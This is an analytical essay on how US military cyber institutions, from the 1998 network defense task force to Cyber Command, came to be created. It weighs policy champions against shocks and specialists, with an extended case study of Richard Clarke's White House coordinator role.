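# Officials, Shocks and the Creation of US Military Cyber Institutions, with Lessons for Advanced AI

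## The officials, their posts and the institutions they built

United States Cyber Command is the military organization that defends the Pentagon's computer networks, supports other American commanders with operations in cyberspace, and helps protect the country against serious cyberattacks. It opened in May 2010 at Fort Meade, Maryland, alongside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified US systems. Every head of Cyber Command has also led the NSA. Twelve years earlier, the first joint unit (one drawn from more than one armed service) for defending military networks was a task force of about two dozen people working out of another agency's offices.

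Getting from one to the other took five reorganizations, and historians disagree about what drove them. The question matters now because governments face transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy, science or the balance of power as much as an industrial revolution. It would help them to know what makes a security establishment take a new technology seriously.

### Who could give orders

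Under American law, the services (the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps) recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commands, the top-level military commands for a region or a function, use those forces in operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on Cyber Command quotes the statute, which defines a combatant command as having "broad, continuing missions" and forces from at least two military departments. Under the U.S. Code, its commander may give orders to the forces assigned to it, and may organize and employ them as the mission requires. A sub-unified command does similar work one level down, under a combatant commander.

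Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, orders run from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the combatant commander. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the Department of Defense quotes this rule and adds that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, have no executive authority to command combatant forces. The Congressional Research Service notes elsewhere that even the Army's chief of staff does not command Army units once they deploy. The services do control equipment and careers, and in the 1990s the equipment included most of the military's computers.

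Most of the people in this history worked outside that line of command. NSA is a "combat support agency" of the Defense Department, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). It supplies commanders with intelligence but does not command them. Its director had a say over the services' eavesdropping units, but not over the people who ran their everyday networks. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, had the same weakness. According to the first task force's official history, which the unit compiled in 2010 under its last name, JTF-GNO, DISA could not simply take charge of network defense because it "did not fit into the chain of command" and so had little influence over the commands.

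Congress created the newer post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) in a December 2004 law, and the office opened the following April, according to the Loras College Library's *Office of the Director of National Intelligence website*. When Mike McConnell took the job in 2007, President Bush said that the DNI advises the president on the intelligence budget, oversees collection and analysis, and tries to make the agencies work together (White House, *President Bush Attends Swearing-In of Mike McConnell as Director of National Intelligence*, 2007). These duties do not include commanding troops.

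White House national security staff are not in the chain of command either. They convene agencies, draft directives and bring problems to the president. They cannot order the Pentagon to act, though a president who agrees with them can.

The deputy secretary of defense's role is harder to describe, because the post carries whatever authority the secretary delegates. John Hamre, who held it in the late 1990s, still found the job hard to define after nearly three years (Rhem 2000, *Computer Security, Y2K Effort Top Hamre Accomplishments*).

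The table lists who held which post. The NSA dates come from the agency's list of its former directors, and those for Hamre and Gates come from their official Department of Defense biographies, *John J. Hamre* and *Robert M. Gates*.

| Official | Post | In office | Power to order military forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Clarke | White House national coordinator for security, infrastructure protection and counter-terrorism | 1998–2001 | None |
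| | Special adviser to the president for cyberspace security | 2001–2003 | None |
| Mike McConnell | Director of NSA | May 1992–Feb 1996 | None |
| | DNI | Feb 2007–Jan 2009 | None |
| Kenneth Minihan | Director of NSA | Feb 1996–Mar 1999 | None |
| John Hamre | Deputy secretary of defense | Jul 1997–Mar 2000 | On the secretary's behalf |
| Michael Hayden | Director of NSA | Mar 1999–Apr 2005 | None as director |
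| Keith Alexander | Director of NSA | Aug 2005–2014 | None as director |
| | Commander of Cyber Command | May 2010–2014 | Yes, over assigned forces |
| Robert Gates | Secretary of defense | Dec 2006–Jun 2011 | Yes |

Clarke, Minihan and Hamre were all in office in the second half of 1998, when the Pentagon set up its first task force. McConnell, Alexander and Gates overlapped in office from February 2007 to January 2009. Gates then stayed on under President Obama and is the only defense secretary whom a newly elected president has asked to remain. Of the seven officials, only Gates could create a command by signing a memo, while the others had to persuade someone else.

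### From a task force to a command

In June 1997 an NSA red team, a group assigned to attack its own side's systems to expose weaknesses, broke into military headquarters networks during an exercise. The following February the Pentagon found real intruders. After both episodes, senior officials asked who was in charge of defending the networks, but nobody was.

The Joint Chiefs chose to create a task force on 23 July 1998. JTF-GNO's history describes this as a temporary answer, adopted because DISA lacked authority and choosing among the combatant commands would have taken too long. The secretary of defense approved the charter of Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense (JTF-CND) on 4 December, and the unit started work on 30 December. Its commander was Major General John Campbell, an Air Force fighter pilot. He also became vice director of DISA, which housed the unit and lent it a round-the-clock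 monitoring center.

Campbell's double appointment was an early version of the dual hat, in which one officer holds two posts. The term now usually refers to the officer who leads both NSA and Cyber Command. The arrangement links an agency that has the skill to a command that has the authority, without merging them.

In October 1999 the task force moved under US Space Command, a combatant command, though its staff stayed in Washington. The move mattered because only combatant commands may conduct combat operations under the president and the secretary of defense, according to a Pentagon participant's first-person account in FCW's *The 20-year climb to an elevated CyberCom* (2017).

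The Pentagon then added planning attacks on other countries' networks to the unit's work, and the unit became Joint Task Force-Computer Network Operations. JTF-GNO's history dates the new name to 1 April 2001, after a decision in early 2000, but U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* states that the change was complete by the end of 1999. JTF-GNO's account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

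Space Command dissolved in October 2002, and US Strategic Command, which also controls the nuclear forces, took over the task force. The task force had more than 100 people by then. In August 2003 Strategic Command's head, Admiral James Ellis, split attack from defense again and assigned attack to a small staff at Fort Meade. In June 2004 the defensive half absorbed part of DISA's monitoring work and became Joint Task Force-Global Network Operations (JTF-GNO), with DISA's director in command. Ellis's successor, General James Cartwright, soon turned the attack staff into the Joint Functional Component Command-Network Warfare (JFCC-NW) and placed it under the director of NSA. Hayden therefore also held a military command in his last months at the agency, and Alexander inherited it.

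Warner, in *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, attributes this division to Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld, whereas the task force's history names Ellis and Cartwright. Both accounts can be right, since the two officers reported to Rumsfeld. But credit for a reorganization can easily be given to people higher or lower in the chain of command, which makes it harder to say who caused it.

On 23 June 2009 Gates ordered Strategic Command to merge the two halves into a sub-unified command, Cyber Command, which began operating on 21 May 2010 with Alexander in charge. JTF-GNO was deactivated that September. Congress authorized making Cyber Command a full combatant command in a 2016 law, President Trump ordered the change in 2017, and it took effect on 4 May 2018.

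Institutionalization means giving a mission a permanent organization, legal authority, budget and staff that outlast the people who pushed for it. By that definition, the process was slow and uneven. Warner reports that Cyber Command opened with just over 500 posts, although planners expected its headquarters to need more than 900 within two years. In late 2012 the Pentagon approved 133 operational teams with 6,187 posts, and the last of them reached full capability only in 2018. The Congressional Research Service reports that the command's headquarters was funded through the Army's operating account until fiscal year 2024. The staff and legislation came well after the founding memo, and Alexander and Gates had both left by the time the command gained its present rank.

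### What stood in the way

Bureaucratic inertia is the tendency of agencies to keep their missions, budgets, career paths and lines of command. Rebecca Slayton's *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021), a history of the military's computer specialists, traces this inertia in each service.

Each service ran its own networks, often without central control. By about 2000 the Navy had 28 commands that independently developed, operated and maintained their own computer systems. The Air Force's Communications Command had more than 54,000 people in 1989. During the cuts after the Cold War, the Air Force moved most of them under the operational units they served, which left the command with fewer than 8,000 people and little prospect of enforcing one security standard. In 1996 the Army put its networking command under a larger one. The services were trying to save money and serve local commanders, not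 to block network defense, but as a result nobody outside a unit was responsible for weaknesses in its machines.

When Joint Staff officers looked for someone to fix this, the services openly resisted. Campbell recalled that they "didn't want any outside agency telling them how to run their networks." He called giving the job to NSA or DISA a non-starter. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense* (2019) record two Navy objections to the draft plans. The first was to a rule that would have given the task force automatic authority over the systems of any force at a certain level of cyber alert. This objection was reasonable, since outside control of its networks could complicate a force's other operations during an attack. The second was that Air Force officers would hold the top two jobs, which looks more like ordinary rivalry between services.

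In January 1998 the Pentagon's chief information officer launched a parallel, department-wide program to coordinate network security, but it had no means of enforcing its mandate. It had approval for at least 30 staff, whom the services and agencies were supposed to supply. By 2001 it had never filled more than 16 posts at once, and some officials told congressional auditors that each part of the department should go on managing its own security.

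Status mattered as much as control. The military divides its work into warfighting and support, and computing counted as support. At a conference in 1995, Pentagon skeptics joked that information warfare was just "computer security with money." In the Navy, a shore-based officer community that was 93 percent female in 1990 did much of the computing and communications work. Its members had no formal training for these jobs, and because the law then barred women from combat roles, most of them could not get the combat experience that led to senior command.

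Promotions followed the same pattern. An Army task force reported in 1997 that promotion boards tended to favor officers with warfighting backgrounds over those with specialist skills. The Army responded by creating a career field for information operations, which gave computing specialists a formal path to promotion. In 2006 it abolished the field and returned most of them to "operations support." Ambitious officers could see that specializing was a poor route to promotion. As a result, the specialists who understood the networks seldom had the rank to change how the services ran them.

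### What moved these organizations?

There are three competing explanations for the creation of US military cyber institutions. The first credits a champion, or policy entrepreneur, an official who uses time, reputation and access to get an institution or policy adopted against resistance. The second credits a shock, or focusing event, a sudden event such as a serious intrusion that makes leaders attend to a problem they had neglected. The third credits specialists below the top leadership, who built units, wrote doctrine and made cyber careers possible. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (2025), a study of the Army's decision to create a cyber branch, makes a strong version of the third argument.

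These explanations can all be partly true, so we need evidence that distinguishes between them. Timing helps, because an intrusion cannot have inspired a proposal that was already written, though it may have led officials to consider it. Failures help too. Minihan spent several years in senior intelligence posts trying, without much success, to get colleagues to take computer security seriously, which suggests that a determined official was not enough. Intrusions alone were not enough either. In 1990 and 1991, Dutch teenagers broke into at least 34 Defense Department computers, some of them during preparations for the Gulf War, but the Pentagon went another seven years without a joint unit to direct its defenses.

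Comparing the services is probably the best available test of how much shocks explain. All of them faced the same threats and the same new Cyber Command. The Army created a new branch in 2014, the Air Force had mostly relabeled its communications field, and the Navy had no dedicated career field for cyber operators until Congress intervened almost a decade later. A common shock doesn't explain such different choices well, though it might explain why the Pentagon as a whole was reorganizing at all.

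The sources also need care. Many of the best accounts come from participants, and *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* points out that the familiar story of successive "wake-up calls" began in the 1990s with Pentagon insiders arguing for more attention to the subject. Official histories can also get the sequence wrong. JTF-GNO's history dates Presidential Decision Directive 63, which made protecting critical infrastructure a national priority, to October 1997 and attributes it to that summer's exercise. President Clinton signed the directive in May 1998, three months after the Pentagon discovered the February intrusion, so the exercise cannot have been the only cause.

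## The case that determined officials drive reorganization

Supporters of the champion account observe that governments can know about a problem for years and do nothing. They argue that change needs someone who will keep pressing for it, and they disagree mainly about who that person has to be. The political scientist John Kingdon made the argument about American government as a whole. Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen, who study armed forces, reached opposite conclusions about whether the decisive push comes from civilians or from generals.

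### How problems meet proposals

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition, such as insecure networks, as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often with no crisis in mind. The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration and shifts in what leaders want. Leaders can therefore neglect a good proposal because they are worried about something else, or want to fix a problem for which nobody has a workable plan.

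Kingdon meant his framework for problems that people can interpret in more than one way, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in a survey of this research. Network security is one such problem, because officials could treat a break-in as a crime, a maintenance failure, espionage or an attack, and each interpretation suggested a different agency to take charge.

A policy window is a short period when the streams come together. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), people must be paying close attention to the problem, a workable solution must exist, and policymakers must have the motive and opportunity to choose it. Most windows close unused, because attention often shifts to another problem before officials can work out a solution from scratch. A sudden intrusion may open a window, but on this theory it usually won't lead to reorganization unless someone already has a plan.

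The person with the plan is called a policy entrepreneur. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues quote Kingdon's definition of such people as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" and add that, in his framework, the streams cannot join without them. Policy entrepreneurs may hold elected office, work in an agency or sit outside government. Kingdon thought that, like business entrepreneurs, they invest their own resources in the hope of a later return.

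Kingdon compared champions to "surfers waiting for the big wave." Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* takes this to imply that their environment matters more than what they do. In his theory, champions use opportunities and shape the results, but seldom create the opportunities themselves.

### Civilians or generals?

Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), examined Britain, France and Germany between the world wars and argued that armed forces rarely innovate on their own, because commanders want to reduce uncertainty and settled doctrine helps them do so. In later writing that the Niskanen Center discusses, he lists possible civilian intervention as one source of that uncertainty. The services that most need outside pressure therefore also have a reason to resist it.

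Civilians also lack the knowledge to write doctrine themselves. In Posen's model, as Small Wars Journal (2025) summarizes it, they lend their power to a military maverick, a professional officer who agrees that change is necessary and has the expertise to develop the new concepts. Posen's examples include British air defense, which he thought owed a great deal to civilian intervention in the late 1930s.

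Rosen disputed this in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He argued that the Royal Air Force had already built the command, communications and warning arrangements it needed to adopt radar quickly once the technology matured, and that civilians sped up a change already under way. He saw the same pattern in the US Army's helicopter forces, where memos from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara sped up work that Army officers had begun.

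Rosen's own explanation of peacetime innovation centers on officers' careers. Respected senior officers conclude that the conditions of war have changed and develop a "theory of victory," an idea of how their service could win under the new conditions. They turn this idea into tasks that units must learn, then create promotion paths so that younger officers who master the tasks can rise to senior command. Admiral William Moffett did this for American naval aviation between the wars. Billy Mitchell, an Army airman, campaigned publicly for air power in the same period and drew attention to it, but he lacked legitimacy inside his service. Rosen argues that such mavericks often harden resistance.

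Promotions matter because a new way of fighting needs senior officers to defend it after its first sponsor retires. If officers who adopt it can't get past colonel, ambitious people will avoid it, and eventually it will have no such defenders. President Kennedy pressed the Army to take up counterinsurgency. The Army complied on paper, but advising foreign forces did not help an officer's career, and the effort failed. The Army's short-lived career field for information operations looks like a similar case.

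The disagreement affects whom to credit for the cyber institutions. Under Posen's theory, credit would go to a civilian with authority, such as Gates, working with an officer who had technical knowledge, such as Alexander. Under Rosen's, it would go to whichever generals changed the kind of officer who reached the top. Denny (2013) used a marker similar to Rosen's in *The Cyberspace Domain Path to a New Service*, listing the rise of home-grown cyber officers to four-star rank among the events that could lead to a separate cyber service.

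Rosen also has a stricter standard for success. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999) quotes his definition of a major innovation, which requires one of a service's main combat arms to change how it operates and to abandon or downgrade traditional missions. Gates did not require any service to make such a change when he set up Cyber Command. Its founders could therefore be successful champions in Kingdon's sense without having achieved what Rosen calls a major innovation.

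### What champions do

A champion usually starts by describing the problem as a version of something the boss already fears. A defense secretary is unlikely to study network architecture but will listen to a warning that an enemy could disable American forces. In *Delegate to Innovate*, Clare (2026) studied two Cold War officers who delivered new weapons unusually fast, Admiral Hyman Rickover with nuclear submarines and General Bernard Schriever with intercontinental missiles. Both offered an answer to a Soviet threat that already worried officials in Washington.

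Effective framing doesn't make a claim true, though. Petridou and colleagues give the example of George W. Bush and Dick Cheney, who used the political climate after the September 11 attacks to win political support for the false claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and firm links to al-Qaeda.

The champion also needs to have a proposal ready before anyone asks for one. For a new military unit, this means working out who will command it, whom it can give orders to and where its people will come from. A leader alarmed by a crisis can then approve the proposal instead of commissioning a study. A dated proposal also shows historians what its author wanted before the crisis.

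Then the proposal has to reach someone who can approve it. Clare writes that senior leaders have little time for any one project, and the subordinates who do have time lack the authority. A champion with access to a leader can use some of that leader's authority, but only briefly. Clare argues that making someone a "special assistant" to the secretary of defense, or having that person report directly to the secretary, is not enough, because such a person is only a peer of the other senior officials and must go back to the secretary whenever one of them refuses to cooperate.

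Placing allies extends a champion's influence beyond one office and one term. H. R. McMaster, an Army officer and historian who had criticized the military leadership of the Vietnam War, was twice passed over for brigadier general. He succeeded in 2008, and contemporary accounts cited by CIMSEC, a naval affairs website, suggest that his promotion required bringing General David Petraeus back from Iraq to chair the promotion board. It is harder for civilians to help allies this way because the services largely run their own promotions.

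The most powerful step an official can take is to move into a post with command authority, or persuade a superior to add that authority to their current post. Clare wants the secretary of defense to take back powers that many officials normally share, give them to one named leader and protect that leader from the rest of the Pentagon. Rickover's organization straddled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could draw on the powers of both. The dual hat at Fort Meade is a similar arrangement. Rickover fielded the first nuclear submarine five years after the Navy decided to pursue nuclear propulsion. A command that operates on networks has no comparable finished product, so its champions' success is harder to judge.

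### Predictions that could fail

If champions drive reorganization, change should follow a champion's arrival in a post with authority. The account is much weaker if the Pentagon usually reorganized before the relevant official took office, or long afterward at someone else's urging.

The changes between October 2002 and early 2005 fit this account poorly. None of the seven officials in the table above had recently taken a post with authority over forces, and Ellis, Cartwright and perhaps Rumsfeld made the decisions. Cartwright could be added to the list, since he reorganized the attack staff soon after taking over Strategic Command. But if a champion can be added for every reorganization, no evidence could count against the account.

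If determined officials drive reorganization, projects that still lack staff, money or legal authority should also stall when their champion leaves. JTF-CND was arguably still such a project when Hamre left office in March 2000, yet by late 2002 its staff had grown to several times the original number. His departure made little visible difference, which counts against giving him most of the credit.

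Finally, the new organization should match the design its champion proposed. This is probably the most informative prediction, because several officials may want a reorganization but disagree about its form. The relevant features are those that the champion proposed in writing and rivals opposed. The choice of NSA's director to lead Cyber Command could be one, since DISA's director already led the defensive half and the Pentagon could have appointed a separate general. A joint headquarters with a round-the-clock watch center is much weaker evidence, because almost anyone's plan would have included one.

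Even when the timing fits, the champion may not have caused the reorganization. Leaders sometimes appoint a champion because they have already decided to change something. To tell the difference, we would need to know what the leader wanted before the champion made the case.

### Who tells the story, and who gets left out

Much of the evidence about these officials comes from the officials themselves. Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a 2016 history of American cyber war, shows both the value of such evidence and the problem with it. According to a review by the Federation of American Scientists, Kaplan seems to have interviewed almost all the major participants, and the book's most interesting disclosures are about bureaucratic history, including who met whom, who got which post and who may have hated whom. Kaplan writes that when Alexander took over NSA in 2005, Hayden left "seething with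 suspicion" toward him after an earlier struggle over turf.

A history built on interviews can easily give its sources too much credit. People remember their own meetings better than the work of staff they never met, and they have reputations to protect. People who weren't interviewed tend to be left out. Secrecy makes this worse because historians have fewer documents to check the interviews against.

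Defenders of the champion account can reply that much of the evidence they need can be checked, including the dates of appointments, the signatures on directives and the texts of any proposals the government has released. Participants also contradict one another. Hayden and Alexander had little reason to flatter each other, so credit that either gives the other is stronger evidence than credit he gives himself. Rival explanations face the same problem. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations*, which credits officers below the top, also draws on interviews with central figures and on their writings. These points justify using interviews, but a claim that rests only on an official's memory of his own importance should carry little weight.

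Selection is a harder problem, because writers often choose which advocates to study after they know whose reforms succeeded. If failed reforms had equally determined advocates, determination explains little about why others succeeded. Clare's two main cases are both successes. Isaacson and colleagues tested ideas from Posen and Rosen on Israel's forces from 1948 to 1982, the North Vietnamese army from 1965 to 1970 and the Chaco War of the 1930s between Bolivia and Paraguay. They concluded that senior advocates and open career paths help innovation succeed, but they acknowledge that the innovations in all three cases were successful.

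Kingdon's framework can make the problem worse, because it is flexible enough to fit most outcomes. *Kingdon à la Carte* (Howlett, McConnell and Perl) warns that scholars who mistake the framework's metaphor for a model will find it harder to develop testable theories. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) uses the framework but concedes that most scholars apply it superficially.

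Rosen partly answers the selection objection by including failures. The Royal Navy's carrier aviation and the US Army's counterinsurgency effort both had outside support but no durable promotion path inside their services, as his theory would predict. But two failures are a small sample, and anyone who looks for a missing promotion path after a reform has failed will probably find one.

For the cyber institutions, following the same official through different posts may be more useful, since ability and conviction should stay roughly constant while authority changes. The careers of McConnell and Alexander both allow this comparison. Clarke never had authority over military forces, so his record from 1998 to 2003 should show how far a champion can get by persuasion.

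## Richard Clarke and the limits of a White House coordinator

In May 1998 President Clinton appointed Richard Clarke to coordinate the protection of the country's computer networks. Clarke was a career civil servant who already ran counterterrorism policy on the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defense policy. He worked on network security for almost five years, under two presidents. Throughout, he could not give an agency an order or set its budget, so he had to persuade people who could.

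### What the coordinator could order

Clinton created the post in PDD-62, a directive on counterterrorism. He set out its network security duties in a companion directive, the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), or PDD-63. PDD-63 covered critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as electric power, telecommunications and banking that the economy and the government need to function. Clinton wanted the country to be able to protect these systems within five years.

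Clarke's new title was National Coordinator for Security, Infrastructure Protection and Counter-Terrorism. According to an annex to PDD-63, the holder "will not direct Departments and Agencies." He could commission studies, run simulations for senior officials and start a public awareness campaign. He could also chair a committee of officials at assistant secretary level or above, and join cabinet-level meetings as a full member when infrastructure came up. He could offer advice on spending during the normal budget process. The staff who would draft a national plan were not his own. Other departments lent them, the Commerce Department housed them, and their office was due to close in 2001 unless the president extended it.

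Clinton left the real responsibility with the departments. Each had to protect its own systems, write a plan within 180 days and carry it out within two years. The Pentagon kept the lead on national defense, and private companies would take part voluntarily.

There was a good reason for keeping the coordinator weak. According to *National Policy Coordination*, by the staff of the 9/11 Commission, the officials who drafted PDD-62 had in mind the Iran-Contra affair, a 1980s scandal in which National Security Council staff secretly ran their own operations. White House staff don't go through Senate confirmation, and Congress has little oversight of what they do, so letting them direct operations would have put those operations largely beyond its reach.

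Clarke described the job similarly to reporters on the day of the announcement. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Richard Clarke* (1998), he said that a lead agency would take charge of each problem and that the White House worked on policy, not operations. When a reporter asked whether China was behind a recent break-in at the Pentagon, Clarke referred the question to the Pentagon and the Justice Department, adding that the White House often did not know the answers to such questions.

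He also gave a good account of what a coordinator can do. Every year his staff gathered officials from a dozen or so agencies, gave them an imaginary attack (in 1997, a cyberattack) and asked who would do what. Sometimes two agencies claimed the same job, and sometimes none did. Meetings like these can expose a gap in responsibility, but an official with authority over the agencies still has to fill it.

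### Access as a substitute for authority

Clarke had more influence than his formal powers suggest, at least on terrorism. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that his counterterrorism committee came to report directly to cabinet members, although it formally answered to their deputies. He also belonged to a small group that met without aides to discuss Osama bin Laden. Some officials complained that he misled them about presidential decisions or interfered in their chain of command, and several wanted him fired. But Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, who told the investigators "I wanted a pile driver," kept him on.

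Clarke had less success influencing budgets. He worked with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget, to work out what agencies across the government were spending on counterterrorism. But the CIA's budget went through separate procedures in which he had less say. CIA officials told the investigators that he kept promising them more budget support but could never deliver it.

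Clarke's influence also depended on who was president. The Bush administration kept him in January 2001 but made his committee report to the deputies again, which he regarded as a demotion. That month he asked for urgent cabinet-level decisions on al-Qaeda, but cabinet members did not meet on it until 4 September. Bush's advisers said the deputies needed time to work through the policy first, which may be true. Even so, Clarke had the same convictions and much the same formal powers as before, and had mainly lost direct access to the people who made decisions.

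### The national plan

Clarke's first major work on cybersecurity was the White House's *National Plan for Information Systems Protection*, published in January 2000. In an opening message, he called it the first attempt by any national government to design a way to protect its cyberspace. The plan set out ten programs for tasks such as detecting intrusions, sharing warnings and training specialists. Clarke thought trained people were the most urgent need. The plan was supposed to begin operating by December 2000 and be fully working by May 2003.

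The drafters took care not to claim powers that Clarke lacked. They wrote that federal agencies "will" act, but that private companies "could" act. Clarke promised that the government would not dictate solutions to industry and would avoid regulation. The drafters stated that the plan was not a budget decision document, which left OMB to decide each agency's funding in the usual way.

The plan reported that civilian departments had already assessed their weaknesses and drawn up plans to fix them, and that an expert team had been assigned to analyze the results. Its most ambitious proposal was a network of intrusion sensors on civilian agencies' systems, with analysts at a central office watching for attacks. The drafters hoped to connect 22 critical sites by October 2000.

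These efforts may not have changed the agencies much. In September 2001 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the results of Clinton's directive, PDD-63. GAO found that officials' outreach had raised awareness and encouraged companies to share information, but that there was little analysis of how industries depended on one another. Agencies had taken only initial steps toward their own protection plans, which the directive required them to finish carrying out by May 2000.

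### "Digital Pearl Harbor"

On 9 October 2001, four weeks after the September 11 attacks, Bush named Clarke special adviser to the president for cyberspace security. The administration had been working for months on an order to reorganize infrastructure protection, as Nextgov's *Cybersecurity point man appointed* reported, and Clarke had been pressing for more attention to cybersecurity before September. The attacks may therefore have sped up a change that was already coming. They also led to Clarke having two superiors, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, and Tom Ridge, who ran the new Office of Homeland Security.

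A week later, the White House issued an order making Clarke chair of a board whose members included the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The chair "may propose" policies to the appropriate officials, but the order left every agency's existing authority unchanged. Clarke gained somewhat more authority and staff, according to Route Fifty's *Bush establishes cybersecurity board* (2001), while OMB's director received overall responsibility for security policy across the government. The Congressional Research Service (2001) judged that the order had similar aims to PDD-63 and was written on the assumption that much of the earlier work would continue.

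Clarke therefore still had to rely on argument. InformationWeek's *Tenacity Carries The Cybersecurity Message*, a profile from his early months in the job, reported that his staff of half a dozen had no regulatory authority. His best-known warning was of a "digital Pearl Harbor," an attack on one part of the country's computer systems that would spread to others and shut down hospitals, airports and utilities. He didn't think past incidents were a good guide to this danger, and he wanted officials and companies to examine their systems' vulnerabilities and assume that an enemy would eventually exploit them.

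That reasoning was sound but incomplete, because knowing that a vulnerability exists is not enough to judge how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. John Hamre, the former deputy secretary of defense, had seen the Pentagon's worst intrusions at first hand. In Frontline's 2003 interview *john hamre*, he called cyberterrorism a serious problem but ranked it toward the bottom of the threats the government had to worry about, below physical, chemical and biological attacks. Howard Schmidt, who succeeded Clarke, rejected the charge of exaggeration. In The New Atlantis' *Is Cyberspace Secure?*, he argued that recent attacks had done less damage partly because people had spent two years paying attention to security. His argument could be right, but it is hard to test, since an attack might do little damage either because the defenses worked or because the threat was smaller than Clarke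 thought.

The comparison with Pearl Harbor also encouraged people to look out for a single spectacular attack, when most of the damage at the time came from computer worms and data theft. Clarke estimated that the Nimda worm had cost about $3 billion, but it attracted little notice because it struck a week after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001.

Persuasion worked best when the people Clarke needed already wanted to help. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 300,000 computers. Clarke said in *Cyber War!*, a 2003 television documentary, that internet companies warned him one afternoon that all of these machines would start flooding the White House website at eight that evening. By his account, he and the companies agreed on a way to block the traffic, and the attack failed. The companies had the technical control to stop the flood and their own reasons to do so. It was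 much harder to persuade them to spend money for years on security that their customers weren't asking for.

### The strategy and the resignation

Clarke spent much of his last year in government on the National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace, which the White House released as a draft in September 2002 and in final form in February 2003. According to Datamation, critics complained that the draft was a long-winded recommendation for companies to improve their own security. Dan Woolley, an executive at a network security company, called it "very soft" and wanted policies and mandates. His company stood to gain from mandates, but other critics made the same complaint.

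Clarke's lack of authority explains only part of this softness. He told InformationWeek that the government was incapable of writing regulations that would create computer security, so he might have left private companies alone even if his office had been more powerful. His record with federal agencies is a fairer test of how much his lack of authority limited him, because he accepted in the national plan that the president and Congress could order those agencies to secure their networks.

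Clarke resigned in early 2003. Datamation, citing a Reuters report, said he left because he was dissatisfied with the jobs on offer in the new Department of Homeland Security, which would have been a step down. Clarke did not comment publicly on this explanation at the time. On 28 February, Bush rewrote the 2001 order in *Executive Order 13286* (2003), which abolished both Clarke's board and the special adviser's post, according to The IT Law Wiki. The government was moving many functions into the new department that winter, so Clarke's resignation was probably not the only reason the office he had built around himself closed so soon after he left.

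Opinions of Clarke's record were mixed even among people who admired him. Woolley called him a real champion of security but wasn't sure he had accomplished anything beyond raising awareness. Mike Rasmussen, an industry analyst, said he had seen plenty of communication from Clarke's office and no action, though he allowed that the office had laid a lot of groundwork.

The case for Clarke is that awareness has to come first. While he held the job, two successive presidents issued orders on protecting the country's networks, and the government published a national plan and then a national strategy for doing so. He also brought in people who carried on the work. Schmidt, his vice chair on the board, returned to the White House in 2009 as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. But Schmidt had been Microsoft's chief security officer before he worked for Clarke, so it would be an exaggeration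 to say Clarke trained him in the subject.

Some evidence also suggests that the awareness was limited. Clarke told a conference of hackers in 2007 that he had once handed Bush a letter about what the country should do to secure cyberspace. *Former National Security Boss* (Vaas 2007) reports that Clarke thought Bush had signed it without reading it. Clarke also accused the administration of cutting the necessary research. He was by then a critic of Bush, so his account needs some corroboration, and Washingtonian's *Hacking the Bad Guys* provides a little. It reports that Bush looked incredulous when Mike McConnell warned him in 2007 that American banks and power grids were open to attack. Bush had by then been in office for more than six years, and his administration had published a national strategy on the subject.

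### How much reached the military

Clarke's work seems to have had very little effect on how the armed forces organized themselves. PDD-63 required the Pentagon to write a protection plan, and the national plan set it deadlines for finding and fixing weak points. But the Pentagon was already weighing two proposals for its first network defense task force when Clinton signed the directive. By January 2000, Clarke's plan listed that task force as a completed item, and its drafters had modeled their civilian sensor network on the Pentagon's system.

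Under Bush's 2001 order, the secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence remained responsible for the security of their own systems. Clarke's board only had to be "reasonably cognizant" of programs to protect national security systems.

Clarke sometimes told the story in a way that made his role seem larger. In Kirk's documentary, he said that "we" had put together the team of hackers for the Pentagon's 1997 exercise, although NSA's director had proposed the attack and NSA's people carried it out. He may have meant the government in general, but a viewer could easily think his office had run the exercise.

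The Pentagon had its own coordinating office, whose troubles suggest that Clarke's were not just due to his personality or to working from the White House. In January 1998 Hamre created the Defense-Wide Information Assurance Program under the department's chief information officer. It was supposed to bring consistent security to between two and three million computers.

GAO's *Information Security* (2001) explains why the program never filled more than 16 of its 30 or more planned posts. Hamre's memo called for full operation by August 1998, but officials did not approve an implementation plan until February 1999. The services and agencies supposed to lend it people often said they were short of staff themselves. Some posts were hard to fill because they seemed bad for a career. By the time of the audit only 12 people were left, most of them from NSA and DISA. They could not compel anyone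 to answer a request for information, and defense officials could not tell the auditors the department's total spending on network security.

Some officials told GAO that the existing level of coordination would not have come about without the program, which sponsored or joined at least 39 working groups. But in July 2003 GAO was still reporting that the department had to do more to put basic security requirements into practice.

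The network defense task force began the same year, belonged to the same department and faced the same threat. Unlike the policy unit, it had a commander and a place in the military chain of command, and its staff multiplied within four years while the policy unit didn't grow. The comparison isn't perfect, because it is easier to argue for people who watch for intruders around the clock than for people who write policy.

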